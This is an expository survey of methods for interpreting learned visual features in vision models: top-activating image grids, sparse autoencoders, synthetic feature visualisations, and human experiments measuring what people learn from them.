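# Judging learned visual features by their top-activating images and by hand-made tests

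## What a learned visual feature is and why researchers look at images to judge it

A vision model is a neural network that computes something from an image, such as the name of the main object or the distance to each surface. It learns to do this instead of following steps that a person wrote. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the outputs are good, and the trained network has internal parts that respond more strongly to some images than to others. Some parts respond to edges, some to dog faces, and some to things people can't easily name. To find out what a part represents, researchers usually look at the images that make it respond most. If they suspect it represents an abstract concept, such as symmetry or sameness, they may also make a small set of test images by hand and check whether the response follows the concept.

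### From pixels to activations

An image typically enters the network as a square of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. A convolutional network slides small filters across it. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes an early eight-layer classifier whose first layer has 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The layer then keeps only the largest total in each small neighbourhood, which leaves a grid of 55 by 55 numbers per filter. Each grid is called a channel, or feature map. The 96 channels hold 290,400 numbers, and the next layer runs its own filters over them.

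A vision transformer, the newer design, cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Its layers alternate between attention, which moves information between tokens, and small networks that transform each token separately. DINOv2, a widely used model that learned from images without labels, uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so a 224-by-224-pixel image gives 16 rows of 16 patches. There is also a class token, which represents the whole image, so the total is 257, as *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) reports. One version adds four "register" tokens, also meant for global information, for a total of 261. In the base-size model, each token is a list of 768 numbers.

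A *unit* is any part of a network that gives one number, its *activation*, per image or per image position. Channels and neurons are both units. In a transformer, a neuron can mean a single coordinate of a token. A *feature* is a unit, or a direction in the network's internal activity, that someone treats as a detector of something in the image. A direction is a set of weights, one per coordinate. Its activation is the sum of the coordinates, each multiplied by its weight, so a feature can be spread over hundreds of neurons.

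### Why a single neuron is often hard to read

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports many neurons that each seemed to detect one thing, but it also describes a neuron in the convolutional classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues rejected a subtle visual likeness between cats and cars as the explanation, because images they synthesised to excite the neuron contained feline eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. A feature that responds to several unrelated things is called *polysemantic*. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) had already reported neurons in late layers that responded to a variety of concepts, including one whose synthesised image merged a yellow dog with a bathtub.

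Polysemantic neurons also make it hard to trace how a network computes. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relations.

The usual explanation is superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data and showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions if each feature is rare. One network had five features and two dimensions. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so the five directions must overlap, and each axis responds partly to several features. The overlap does little harm when the features seldom occur together, because most of the potential interference never happens (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

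*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes superposition as a hypothesis for large language models and cites work in which polysemantic neurons arise even though the features do not outnumber the neurons. The survey also gives a simpler reason to distrust single coordinates in the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer in a transformer. No operation there singles out the coordinates, so a feature may lie in any direction. In the hidden layer of the transformer's small per-token networks, by contrast, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which makes the coordinates meaningful places to look.

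### Rewriting activity with a sparse autoencoder

If features are directions, someone has to find them. The most common tool at present is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small extra network that researchers train on the activity of a finished model, which they leave unchanged. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, write it as an encoder followed by a decoder:

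$$a = \sigma\left(W_{enc}^{\top}(v - b)\right), \qquad \hat{v} = W_{dec}^{\top}a + b$$

The vector $v$ is the activation to be explained, for example one token of $d = 768$ numbers. The matrix $W_{enc}$ has $d$ rows and $\omega$ columns, $W_{dec}$ has $\omega$ rows and $d$ columns, and $\top$ means that a matrix's rows and columns are swapped. The vector $b$ is a learned offset of length $d$. The function $\sigma$ sets many of its inputs to zero; the simplest choice, ReLU, does this to every negative value. The output $a$ is a list of $\omega$ numbers, most of them zero, and $\hat{v}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $v$.

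Each row of $W_{dec}$ is one item of the *dictionary*. Writing $d_i$ for row $i$, the decoder says only that

$$\hat{v} = b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_\omega d_\omega$$

Items whose $a_i$ is zero drop out, leaving a sum of the few active ones. An item treated as a feature is called a *latent*, and $a_i$ is its activation. Training minimises the squared error $\|v - \hat{v}\|^2$ plus a penalty $\lambda\|a\|_1$, where $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute activations and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy. Many recent SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations. To illustrate the benefit of an SAE, Pach and colleagues compare a neuron in CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text, with a latent from an SAE on the same layer. The neuron responds to objects as different as cellphones and rulers, while the latent responds to parrots.

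In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on DINOv2 with a dictionary of 32,000 latents, about 42 for each coordinate of a token. About eight latents are active on each token, and the reconstruction accounts for more than 88% of the variance in the model's activity. Ordinary SAEs tend to produce different dictionaries from one training run to the next, so Fel and colleagues made every dictionary item a weighted average of activations from real images.

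The sum can be longer. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, one DINOv2 dictionary of 6,144 latents averages 552 active latents per token, while a smaller dictionary on a later layer averages 76. A person can't take in a sum of 552 items by eye, even if each item is clear by itself.

### What a feature responds to, and whether the set is any good

Looking at images can show what a given feature responds to, but not whether the whole set of features is a good account of the model. Even if every latent one inspects is readable, the dictionary may not have found the parts the model works with.

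Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed early on, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that the images that most activate a unit can resemble one another without the unit being special. They took one network trained on handwritten digits and another trained on photographs, and collected the held-out images that most activated single units. Then they did the same for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of units. The images for a random direction resembled one another about as much as the images for a unit did. For one random direction in the digit network, the top images were digits with a straight upper stroke or a round lower one, a pattern that a researcher might take as the meaning of a single unit. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that individual units were no better than random directions for inspecting what the network had learned.

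That conclusion was probably too strong, since it rested on judging rows of pictures by eye. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites later measurements in which units matched meaningful concepts more closely than random directions did. The two results are compatible, because a random direction can have a coherent-looking set of top images and still match any named concept less well than a unit does. Readable images are therefore still weak evidence of having found the right features, since the wrong features can have them too.

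SAEs have the same problem. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random starting point, often fewer than half of its features come back. Two dictionaries can therefore divide up the same model differently even when the individual latents in both look sensible. Fel and colleagues raise different doubts about their own DINOv2 dictionary. A few of its latents are active almost everywhere and carry information about position, and its items cluster more than the theory behind SAEs predicts. They propose, as a working hypothesis, that a token mixes a few typical examples (a rabbit among animals, brown among colours) and that a concept is nearness to such an example. If this is right, a latent could have a good set of top images and still only approximate something that is not a direction.

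### How the practice grew

The practice of characterising a unit by what excites it comes from neuroscience. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats, listening to the cells over a loudspeaker while they projected round light and dark spots. The cells did not respond to the spots, as Hubel and Wiesel (1959) reported in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, they had spent several hours on one cell when they slid in a slide with a black dot and the cell "went off like a machine gun". Changing the slide had cast a faint line of shadow, and the cell was responding to a line at that angle, not to the dot. Had they shown only spots, they might have recorded the cell as unresponsive. Studies of artificial networks have the same problem,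 because the *image pool*, the set of images that researchers search, limits what they can find.

Early work set how researchers use images to judge features. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues considered showing the inputs that activate a unit most, but saw that it would be hard to decide how many to keep, what the inputs have in common, and which part of each is responsible. They preferred to synthesise an input by starting from noise and changing it step by step to raise the activation. On digits and small patches of natural images, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern, and they inferred that a unit has a single preferred input. The neuron that responds to both cats and cars shows that this does not hold in general for larger networks.

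Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, used both top-activating images and a hand-made test to judge a feature in a network of a billion connections, which they trained for three days on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. They searched the network for the neuron that best separated faces from other images, and displayed the 48 test images that activated it most as evidence that it had learned the concept of a face. They also measured its accuracy on 37,000 test images. The neuron classified 81.7% of them correctly, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face" and 74% for the best of 100,000 simple linear filters. When they removed images with faces from the training set, the score fell to 72.5%. But the neuron still misclassified nearly one image in five, which could not be seen from its 48 strongest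 responses. Over a third of the test images were faces, which also made it easier for faces to fill the top 48.

A *grid* is a display of the images or patches that activate a feature most, and a *reading* is the meaning that a person or a model assigns to the feature after looking at the grid. How people choose and crop the images matters a good deal. Zeiler and Fergus gave the grid something close to its present form by showing a feature's nine strongest activations side by side, for a random selection of channels in each layer. Next to the patches they placed reconstructions of the structure in each patch that had caused the activation. The patches for one channel seemed to have nothing in common, until the reconstructions showed that the channel was responding to the grass behind the objects. Zeiler and Fergus also tested what they saw in a direct way that few readings are tested. Pictures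 of an earlier network's first two layers suggested that its filters were too large and too widely spaced, so they shrank the filters from 11 pixels to 7 and halved the spacing, and classification improved.

Since then the number of features has grown much faster than the time anyone has to look at them. Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours on individual neurons, mostly in InceptionV1, which has about 10,000. They offered seven arguments for their curve detectors, and top images were only one of them. Dictionaries are larger, and new ones appear all the time. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares CLIP dictionaries of 12,288 latents across three training runs. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses transcoders, a relative of SAEs, with 49,152 items, about 95% of which are inactive on any one image in CLIP. At ten seconds per grid, looking once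 at each of the 32,000 latents in the DINOv2 dictionary would take almost 89 hours. In practice, nobody looks at most latents, and a paper shows a handful. For example, *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) illustrates its method with the top three concepts for a reference image, each with five pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

### What depends on the reading

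People use readings to change models, so a mistaken reading can do more harm than a wrong caption in a figure. Pach and colleagues put an SAE into the CLIP encoder that supplies images to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, and set one latent to a chosen value on every image token. This made LLaVA's answers include or leave out the corresponding concept, with no change to the text or the language model. The experimenter chooses the latent by its reading, so if the reading is wrong, the edit alters something else, and a few test answers may not reveal the mistake.

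For many object classes in DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found what they call "Elsewhere" latents, which are active all over the image except on the object. These latents depend on the object even though they don't mark it. When Fel and colleagues removed the object from the picture, the latent stopped activating. Anyone who saw only a map of the activations would think the latent detected background. These latents are among the most important for classification, and someone who deleted one to make a classifier ignore backgrounds would be deleting evidence about the object. In an essay on the same work for general readers, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that the regions where a feature is most active need not be the ones that cause the activation, especially in transformers, where information travels a long way between tokens.

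Auditors who inspect a model's features for signs of a problem can also make the opposite error. Barez and colleagues describe absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a more general one on some inputs. In their example from language models, a latent for words that start with S can fail to activate on "short" because a latent for that particular word activates instead. The general latent's top examples would all start with S, so this interpretation of it would look correct. But an auditor who saw that the latent was inactive and concluded that no such word was present would be wrong, and the top examples would not reveal the mistake.

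## How a grid of top-activating images is made

To make a grid, a program searches a pool of images for the few on which a given feature is most active. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) described an early version in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*. They treated one unit of a convolutional network as if it were an object detector. They computed its activation on about 10 million image regions, sorted the regions from highest to lowest, removed any that overlapped too much with a higher-scoring one, and displayed the top of the list. They showed the regions separately instead of averaging them because separate examples show the different kinds of input that activate a unit.

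Later versions follow much the same plan:

1. Choose the image pool.
2. Run the model on every image and record the feature's activation at every position.
3. Reduce each image's map of activations to one number.
4. Sort the images by that number.
5. Remove repeats.
6. Keep the top *k*.
7. Crop each image to the region responsible for the activation, or highlight that region.

Most of these steps leave room for choice, and two careful researchers can end up with quite different pictures for the same feature.

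### The image pool

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) ran about 200,000 photographs through two networks of the same design. One had learned to recognise the object classes of ImageNet, and the other kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and streets. Roughly half the photographs were centred on objects and half showed scenes. When they ranked the photographs by the total activation of an early layer, about half of the top 100 were object photographs in both networks (55 and 47). In a late layer, 78 of the top 100 were object photographs for the object network and 24 for the scene network. They would have missed the scene network's preference for scenes if they had searched only object photographs.

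A program that ranks images by activation always returns *k* of them, even if the pool contains nothing that the feature detects. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained PatchSAE, an SAE with 49,152 latents, on CLIP's activity for ImageNet pictures. They then collected the top images for the same latents from ImageNet and from four specialised datasets. One latent responded to hockey and skating. In the datasets of flowers and pets, its mean activation was low, and the top images had no clear connection with hockey. In a dataset of food, its activation was higher, and the top images included one with a hockey game in the background and one of a game character on roller skates. Viewers can't tell from the pictures alone whether the activations were high or low, which is a good reason to print the activation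 on each image, as Girshick and colleagues did.

Some papers search training images and others search held-out ones. Zeiler and Fergus and Girshick and colleagues used held-out images. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) searched ImageNet to see how features behave on the data InceptionV1 was trained on. Held-out images guard against the possibility that the network has fitted particular training images and would respond less to new ones of the same kind. The training set is larger, with about 1.3 million images for ImageNet, which helps if a feature detects something rare. If the model generates images, its own output can be searched instead, as *D-Scope* (2026) does with a fixed set of generated images.

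Running the model is now the easy step, though storing its activations takes disk space. Those of a single layer over ImageNet take up 723 gigabytes, according to the documentation of saev, a Python package for training SAEs on vision transformers. The search needs much less memory, because the program keeps only the top *k* entries so far for each latent and updates the list after every batch. Researchers can also skip the training, because *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 80 trained SAEs. Its toolkit covers more than 75 vision and video models and includes a tool that finds the images that activate each latent most.

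### From a map of activations to one number

A convolutional channel gives one activation per position and an SAE latent gives one per patch, but ranking images requires one number per image. This is usually the largest activation in the map or the mean. The choice can strongly affect the ranking, as an invented example shows. Suppose a feature responds to stripes, its activation map has only four positions per image, and the pool has six images.

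| Image | Top row | Bottom row | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: barcode on a bare table | 9, 0 | 0, 0 | 9 | 2.25 |
| B: striped wallpaper | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C: man in a striped tie | 7, 1 | 0, 0 | 7 | 2 |
| D: zebra filling the frame | 5, 5 | 3, 1 | 5 | 3.5 |
| E: ploughed field | 3, 3 | 3, 2 | 3 | 2.75 |
| F: street with a pedestrian crossing | 0, 0 | 8, 2 | 8 | 2.5 |

With *k* = 3, the grid contains the barcode, the crossing and the tie if images are ranked by maximum, and the wallpaper, the zebra and the field if they are ranked by mean. The barcode has the strongest response in the pool but ranks fifth out of six by the mean. Someone might read the feature as "small, sharp, man-made stripes" if they saw only the maximum grid, or as "a texture that fills the picture" if they saw only the mean grid.

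The same thing happens in real networks. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) trained a classifier so that chosen directions in one layer lined up with chosen concepts, such as "bed" or "person". They compared four rules for reducing an activation map to one number: the mean, the maximum, the mean of the positive values only, and a mixed rule that takes the largest value in each small neighbourhood and then averages those. In the network's second layer, the ten top images for the "person" direction shared a dense texture with the mean, and a dark background with vertical lights with the mixed rule. For "bed", the maximum selected images with boundaries between colours, while averaging selected images with warm colours. They used each rule in training as well as in ranking, so part of the difference may come from the networks rather than from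 how the images were ranked.

Since they had assigned a concept to each direction, they could also measure which rule ranked the concept's images highest. They scored each rule by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random image of the concept gets a higher number than a random image without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Concept | Layer 2, mean | Layer 2, maximum | Layer 16, mean | Layer 16, maximum |
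|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.820 | 0.716 | 0.981 | 0.992 |
| Bed | 0.687 | 0.589 | 0.853 | 0.904 |
| Person | 0.714 | 0.759 | 0.918 | 0.969 |

The maximum scores highest for every concept in the late layer, and the mean scores highest for two of the three concepts in the early layer. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that an object usually occupies one place in a picture, so averaging over the whole map dilutes its signal, whereas colours and textures spread across the map. The mixed rule came within 0.02 of the best score in all six cases, and they adopted it.

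The evidence for SAEs is thinner, but it also suggests that the choice of pooling method matters. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) uses pooled patch activations for a different purpose, to link latents for whole images with latents for their parts. Mean pooling recovered 89% of the valid links and maximum pooling only 22.5%, at almost the same precision.

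For transformers, saev lets a user rank images by the latent's activation on the class token, by its sum over all patches, or by its strongest patch. The sum gives the same order as the mean when every image has the same number of patches. The class token gives one number per image but no map, so no region can be highlighted. Lim and colleagues rank images by the mean over patches, but they decide which latents are active in an image as a whole by counting the patches where each latent exceeds a small threshold (0.2). This count ignores how strongly the latent activates above the threshold, so the wallpaper, the zebra and the field in the invented example would tie at four patches each.

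### Repeats and the size of the grid

Many SAE grids rank patches rather than images, so one image can appear several times. The nine strongest patches in the example have activations 9, 8, 7, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4 and 4. A grid of these patches would show the wallpaper four times and the zebra twice, and would leave out the ploughed field. Neighbouring patches of one object tend to look alike, so a grid full of them makes the feature look more consistent than it is.

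To limit repetition in the grid, Girshick and colleagues removed overlapping regions. *D-Scope* keeps only the strongest patch of each image and leaves out any feature that is active in fewer than a set number of distinct images. By default, saev takes the top 128 patches and then shows each image among them once, so the number of pictures varies. In principle, all 128 patches for a texture latent could come from a single photograph, and the grid would then show only one picture. None of these rules catches two copies of a photograph, or two shots of the same scene, because each counts as a separate image. Removing those requires comparing the images themselves.

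The size of the grid also varies. Zeiler and Fergus showed nine examples per channel, and Chen and colleagues showed ten. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) saves 50 patches per latent, each with the full photograph it came from, so a viewer can see both the detail and the aircraft around it. Zhou and colleagues gave 60 images to the people who labelled their units.

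A larger grid makes exceptions easier to find. Suppose one in ten of a feature's strongest images falls outside its theme, and these misfits are spread evenly through the top of the ranking. A grid of nine then has a 39% chance of containing no misfits, compared with about 0.2% for a grid of 60. But 60 images take longer to look at, and they were still only 0.03% of the photographs in Zhou and colleagues' pool.

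### Finding the region responsible

A photograph contains many things, so interpreting a feature requires knowing which part of the image it responded to. In a convolutional network, the *receptive field* of a unit is the area of the image that can affect its activation at one position. The network's design determines its size, which grows from layer to layer. In the network that Girshick and colleagues used, units in late layers have receptive fields of 195 by 195 pixels in an image of 227 by 227. Cropping to that square keeps about three quarters of the image, so it does little to show what the feature responded to.

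Zhou and colleagues therefore measured which part of the receptive field actually matters, by covering up pieces of the image. For each of a unit's top images they made about 5,000 copies. In each copy they covered a different square of 11 by 11 pixels with a random pattern, moving the square three pixels at a time. They ran every copy through the network and recorded how far the activation changed from its value on the original:

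$$D(q) = a(x) - a(x_q)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation on the original image $x$, and $x_q$ is the copy with the square at position $q$. A large $D(q)$ means that the unit's activation depended strongly on what was at $q$. They then centred each difference map on the position of the unit's strongest response and averaged the maps over the top images.

The measured receptive fields were smaller than the design allows, especially in the last pooling layer. In the scene network's first pooling layer, the measured field was 17.8 pixels wide, close to the theoretical 19. In the last, it was 72 pixels wide against a theoretical 195, or about 14% of the area. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) explains this mathematically. In a deep network, the influence of the pixels approaches a bell-shaped curve over the receptive field, so pixels near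 the edge have little effect.

Zeiler and Fergus located the region by reconstruction and checked the result by covering parts of the image. To make the reconstructions that they placed beside their patches, they set every activation in the layer to zero except the one of interest and ran the network's operations in reverse, down to the pixels. Where the network had kept only the largest value in a neighbourhood, they put that value back in its recorded position. They then moved a grey square across the image, and the channel's activity fell sharply when the square covered the part shown in the reconstruction. In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel responded to the lettering, while the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel. So even a correctly located region shows only what excites the feature, and the model may base its answer on something else.

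Covering parts of an image tests the feature directly, but it can miss parts the unit responds to. If either of two stripes is enough to keep the unit active, covering one at a time changes little, so both will look unimportant. Covering is also slow, since nine top images need about 45,000 runs of the network for one unit.

For transformers, most researchers use a heat map of the patch activations, which the SAE already computes. Lim and colleagues multiply each patch by the latent's activation on it, so that inactive patches go dark and only the yellow flowers, for example, remain visible. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) compares two styles of highlighting on 200 latents from a model that had processed photographs of birds. Explanations with a red-to-blue overlay scored 70.6, and those with coloured outlines around the active patches scored 67.0. The suggested reason is that an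 overlay separates strong from weak regions more clearly, especially when many patches are active.

A heat map for the "Elsewhere" latents in DINOv2 would highlight everything except the object they depend on. Covering the object would reveal the dependence, so this test is worth the extra model runs when the interpretation matters.

### Weaker images and summary numbers

A grid of top images shows only the strongest activations, so it can suggest a meaning that doesn't hold for the rest of the feature's range. To address this, Gorton's study of InceptionV1 showed examples from the whole range. Gorton trained SAEs on five early layers of the network, divided each latent's range from zero to its largest observed activation into ten equal intervals, and displayed random examples from each. For a latent with a maximum of 20, the lowest row would show examples with activations between 0 and 2,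 and the highest row would show those between 18 and 20. If the latent detects one thing, the theme should continue into the lower rows, perhaps more faintly.

The intervals are equally wide but don't hold equal numbers of examples. Most positions in an image produce small activations, as Gorton notes, so the lowest interval usually contains far more examples than the highest. A display with the same number of pictures in each row hides this difference, which a count next to each row would show.

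Gorton also showed the most similar neuron beside each latent, in the same kind of display, so that a viewer can judge whether the SAE has added anything. One latent in an early layer responded fairly cleanly to changes in brightness, while the neuron that contributed most to it was hard to interpret. The SAE split that neuron into several latents, which responded to brightness changes in various directions, colour contrast and more complex patterns. Another latent detected boundaries in general, while the neuron beside it responded more strongly to boundaries with fur on one side. Gorton offers these as examples and does not claim to show how common they are.

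Some displays put the lowest-ranked images beside the highest-ranked. This works well for a feature that can take negative values, because the lowest-ranked images may show an opposite pattern. Zhou and colleagues instead mixed three images with strongly negative scores into the set they gave their labellers, who had to mark all three as not belonging before they could submit an answer. For most SAE latents, the bottom of the ranking is uninformative because the lowest possible activation is zero and nearly every image in the pool may share it. A researcher can then only draw a random sample of inactive images.

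Summary numbers cover the whole pool at once, or at least more of it than a person can look at. Lim and colleagues compute four for each latent. *Firing frequency* is the share of images on which the latent has a positive activation. *Mean activation* is the average over those images only. *Label entropy* measures how many different class labels the top images have, with stronger activations counting for more. If $s_c$ is the sum of the latent's activations on the top images with label $c$, then

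$$p_c = \frac{s_c}{\sum_{c'} s_{c'}}, \qquad H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

If all the top images are hens, $H$ is zero. If hens and fishing nets each account for half of the total activation, $H = \log 2$, or about 0.69, and ten labels with equal shares give about 2.3. *Label standard deviation* measures how far apart the labels are in ImageNet's ordering, which follows a hierarchy of word meanings. A latent for dogs would have high entropy, because ImageNet has many breeds, but a low standard deviation, because the breeds are close together in the ordering. A latent for the colour blue would score high on both.

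These statistics help researchers choose which latents to inspect. In PatchSAE, many latents that were rarely active, weakly active and high in label entropy were uninterpretable. Among interpretable latents, those with low entropy tended to represent a specific class, and those with high entropy a shared style. Lim and colleagues warn that the statistics don't guarantee that a latent is interpretable. Researchers also disagree on how to filter latents by them. Lim and colleagues treat a high mean activation as a sign that a latent is meaningful, whereas *VisualScratchpad* (2026) discards the top 2% of latents by mean activation and by frequency as noise. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) divides each image into 16 cells and requires a latent to be active in more than 320 cells across the whole pool, which is more than 20 images contain. A latent can pass one of these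 filters and fail another, and its grid would not show why.

### Synthetic images

All these displays depend on a pool. Synthetic images avoid this, because a program builds them from noise, as Erhan and colleagues did. In the notation of Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, slightly simplified, the aim is to find

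$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\; \big[\,a(x) - \lambda R(x)\,\big]$$

where $a(x)$ is the feature's activation on image $x$, $R(x)$ is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The method is gradient ascent. At each step the program computes, for every pixel value, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the quantity in brackets, and changes all the pixels a little in the better direction. For a single channel, $a(x)$ can be the activation at one position or the total over the map.

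The penalty's effect is easiest to see for a feature that multiplies the pixels by fixed weights $w$ and adds the results, so that $a(x) = w \cdot x$. Without a penalty, this feature has no best image, because doubling the contrast doubles the activation. With $R(x) = \|x\|^2$, the sum of the squared pixel values, the best image is $x^{*} = w/(2\lambda)$, which has the same pattern as the weights, at a contrast set by the penalty.

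Leaving out the penalty has a worse effect in a deep network, where the search produces an image full of fine-grained noise to which the feature responds strongly. *Feature Visualization* (2017) traces part of this noise to layers that skip positions or keep only the largest value in a neighbourhood, both of which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) adds that networks use fine image patterns that people can't recognise. Nothing like this noise occurs in photographs, so it is of little help in understanding how the model handles them. The penalty, or *regulariser*, keeps the search close to the kind of images the model normally receives.

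Several methods make images optimised to activate a feature look more realistic. One penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which removes noise but also weakens real edges. Another shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random before each optimisation step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. *SALVE* (2025) applies both to the latents of an SAE, together with a penalty on the overall magnitude of the pixel values. A third method restricts the search to images that a separately trained generator can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it unclear which details come from the feature and which from the generator.

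Older methods of this kind fail on large modern networks, including vision transformers. Fel and colleagues compared synthetic images that an earlier method made for a transformer with real photographs, and found that the synthetic images had far more energy in the fine detail. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position (its *phase*). To fix the problem, they hold the strengths at the average for ImageNet photographs and adjust only the phases, which matter most for recognising objects. This halves the number of values to adjust and removes the need to choose $\lambda$. They also average the gradients over the whole run to see which parts of the image affected the feature, and make the rest transparent. But because the strengths are held at an average, a feature that responds to an unusual amount of fine detail may look more ordinary than it is.

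The main advantage of synthesis over a grid is that it can separate what causes the activation from what merely tends to accompany it in photographs. Experiments have tested whether synthetic images also help people understand features better. The main weakness of synthesis is that a single run shows only one extreme example. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose synthetic image suggested the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When the program made several images at once and was set to reward differences between them, some had no eyes, and the common element was the texture of fur. The unit's top photographs supported this broader reading, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled fur. Rewarding differences can also introduce unrelated details that serve only to make the images different.

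*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends synthesis to SAE features in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The method adjusts the model's compressed version of an image at one chosen step. It starts from a picture the model made while the feature was artificially strengthened, rather than from noise. This gives the search a good starting point, but some of what appears in the final image may be left over from that picture.

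## What people learn from a grid, measured

People can find a grid clear and still learn little from it about how the unit behaves on other images. To measure what they learn, researchers show them a grid and ask them to predict the unit's response to new images. Most of this work follows a design from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020).

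### The forced-choice experiment

In each trial, the participant sees two sets of reference images for one unit: nine that activate it most and nine that activate it least. Two new photographs, the query images, appear between the sets. One activates the unit strongly and the other weakly, and the participant has to pick the strong one. Someone who guesses will be right 50% of the time.

Nobody asks participants what the unit detects, so they can succeed just by matching colours or textures. A high score therefore shows that the grid contains usable information about the unit, but it doesn't show that anyone has interpreted the unit correctly.

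Borowski and colleagues used channels of InceptionV1 and defined each channel's activation as the average over its map. They compared natural photographs with synthetic images that a program had optimised to excite the channel, using each kind as reference images. The query images were always photographs. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

| Reference images | Natural | Synthetic |
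|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 91% | 72% |
| One strongest only, second experiment | 73% | 64% |

The margins of error are between two and five percentage points. Without reference images, people performed close to chance. With natural images, they were also more confident, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly.

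This result surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included the photographs only as a baseline. The comparison may favour photographs, since the query images are photographs from the same end of the ranking. They answer that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images. That is reasonable, but the experiment still doesn't show that synthetic images give a less accurate picture of what the unit computes. It also tested only one method of synthesis, and better ones have appeared since.

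In the second experiment, people were more accurate when they saw nine images instead of one, and when they saw the weakest images as well as the strongest. Both changes improved accuracy more for natural images. Three participants said afterwards that the weakest images had been important to their decisions.

People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't, so later studies could recruit from the general public. Borowski and colleagues also compared randomly chosen channels with hand-picked ones, most of which *Feature Visualization* had displayed as good examples. People did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but the difference was not significant for either kind of image. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

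These numbers are close to the best that people can do, because the query images came from the extremes of each channel's range. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) points out that this is easier than predicting the response to randomly chosen images. Even so, Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and could not tell how the participants had done it.

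### Predicting what a change to an image does

If synthetic images isolate what causes a unit's activation, people who see them should be able to predict how the activation changes when part of an image disappears. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

They took photographs that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies of each. In both copies, a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels covered part of the picture. In one copy the square was where it left the activation lowest, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the channel more. They were crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and each of the five groups of 50 saw a different kind of reference image:

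- **None.** People were right 60% of the time.
- **Nine synthetic images.** They were right 67% of the time.
- **Nine photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch.** Accuracy was between 66% and 67% for all three.

Reference images helped a little, and the kind of image made no difference. Part of the 60% probably comes from common sense about pictures. Picking the copy that leaves the main object visible was right 63% of the time, and so was picking the copy whose square hides the less varied pixels, though neither rule uses any information about the channel. The two lead researchers, who knew the task thoroughly and were certainly trying, did only one to six points better than the crowd workers.

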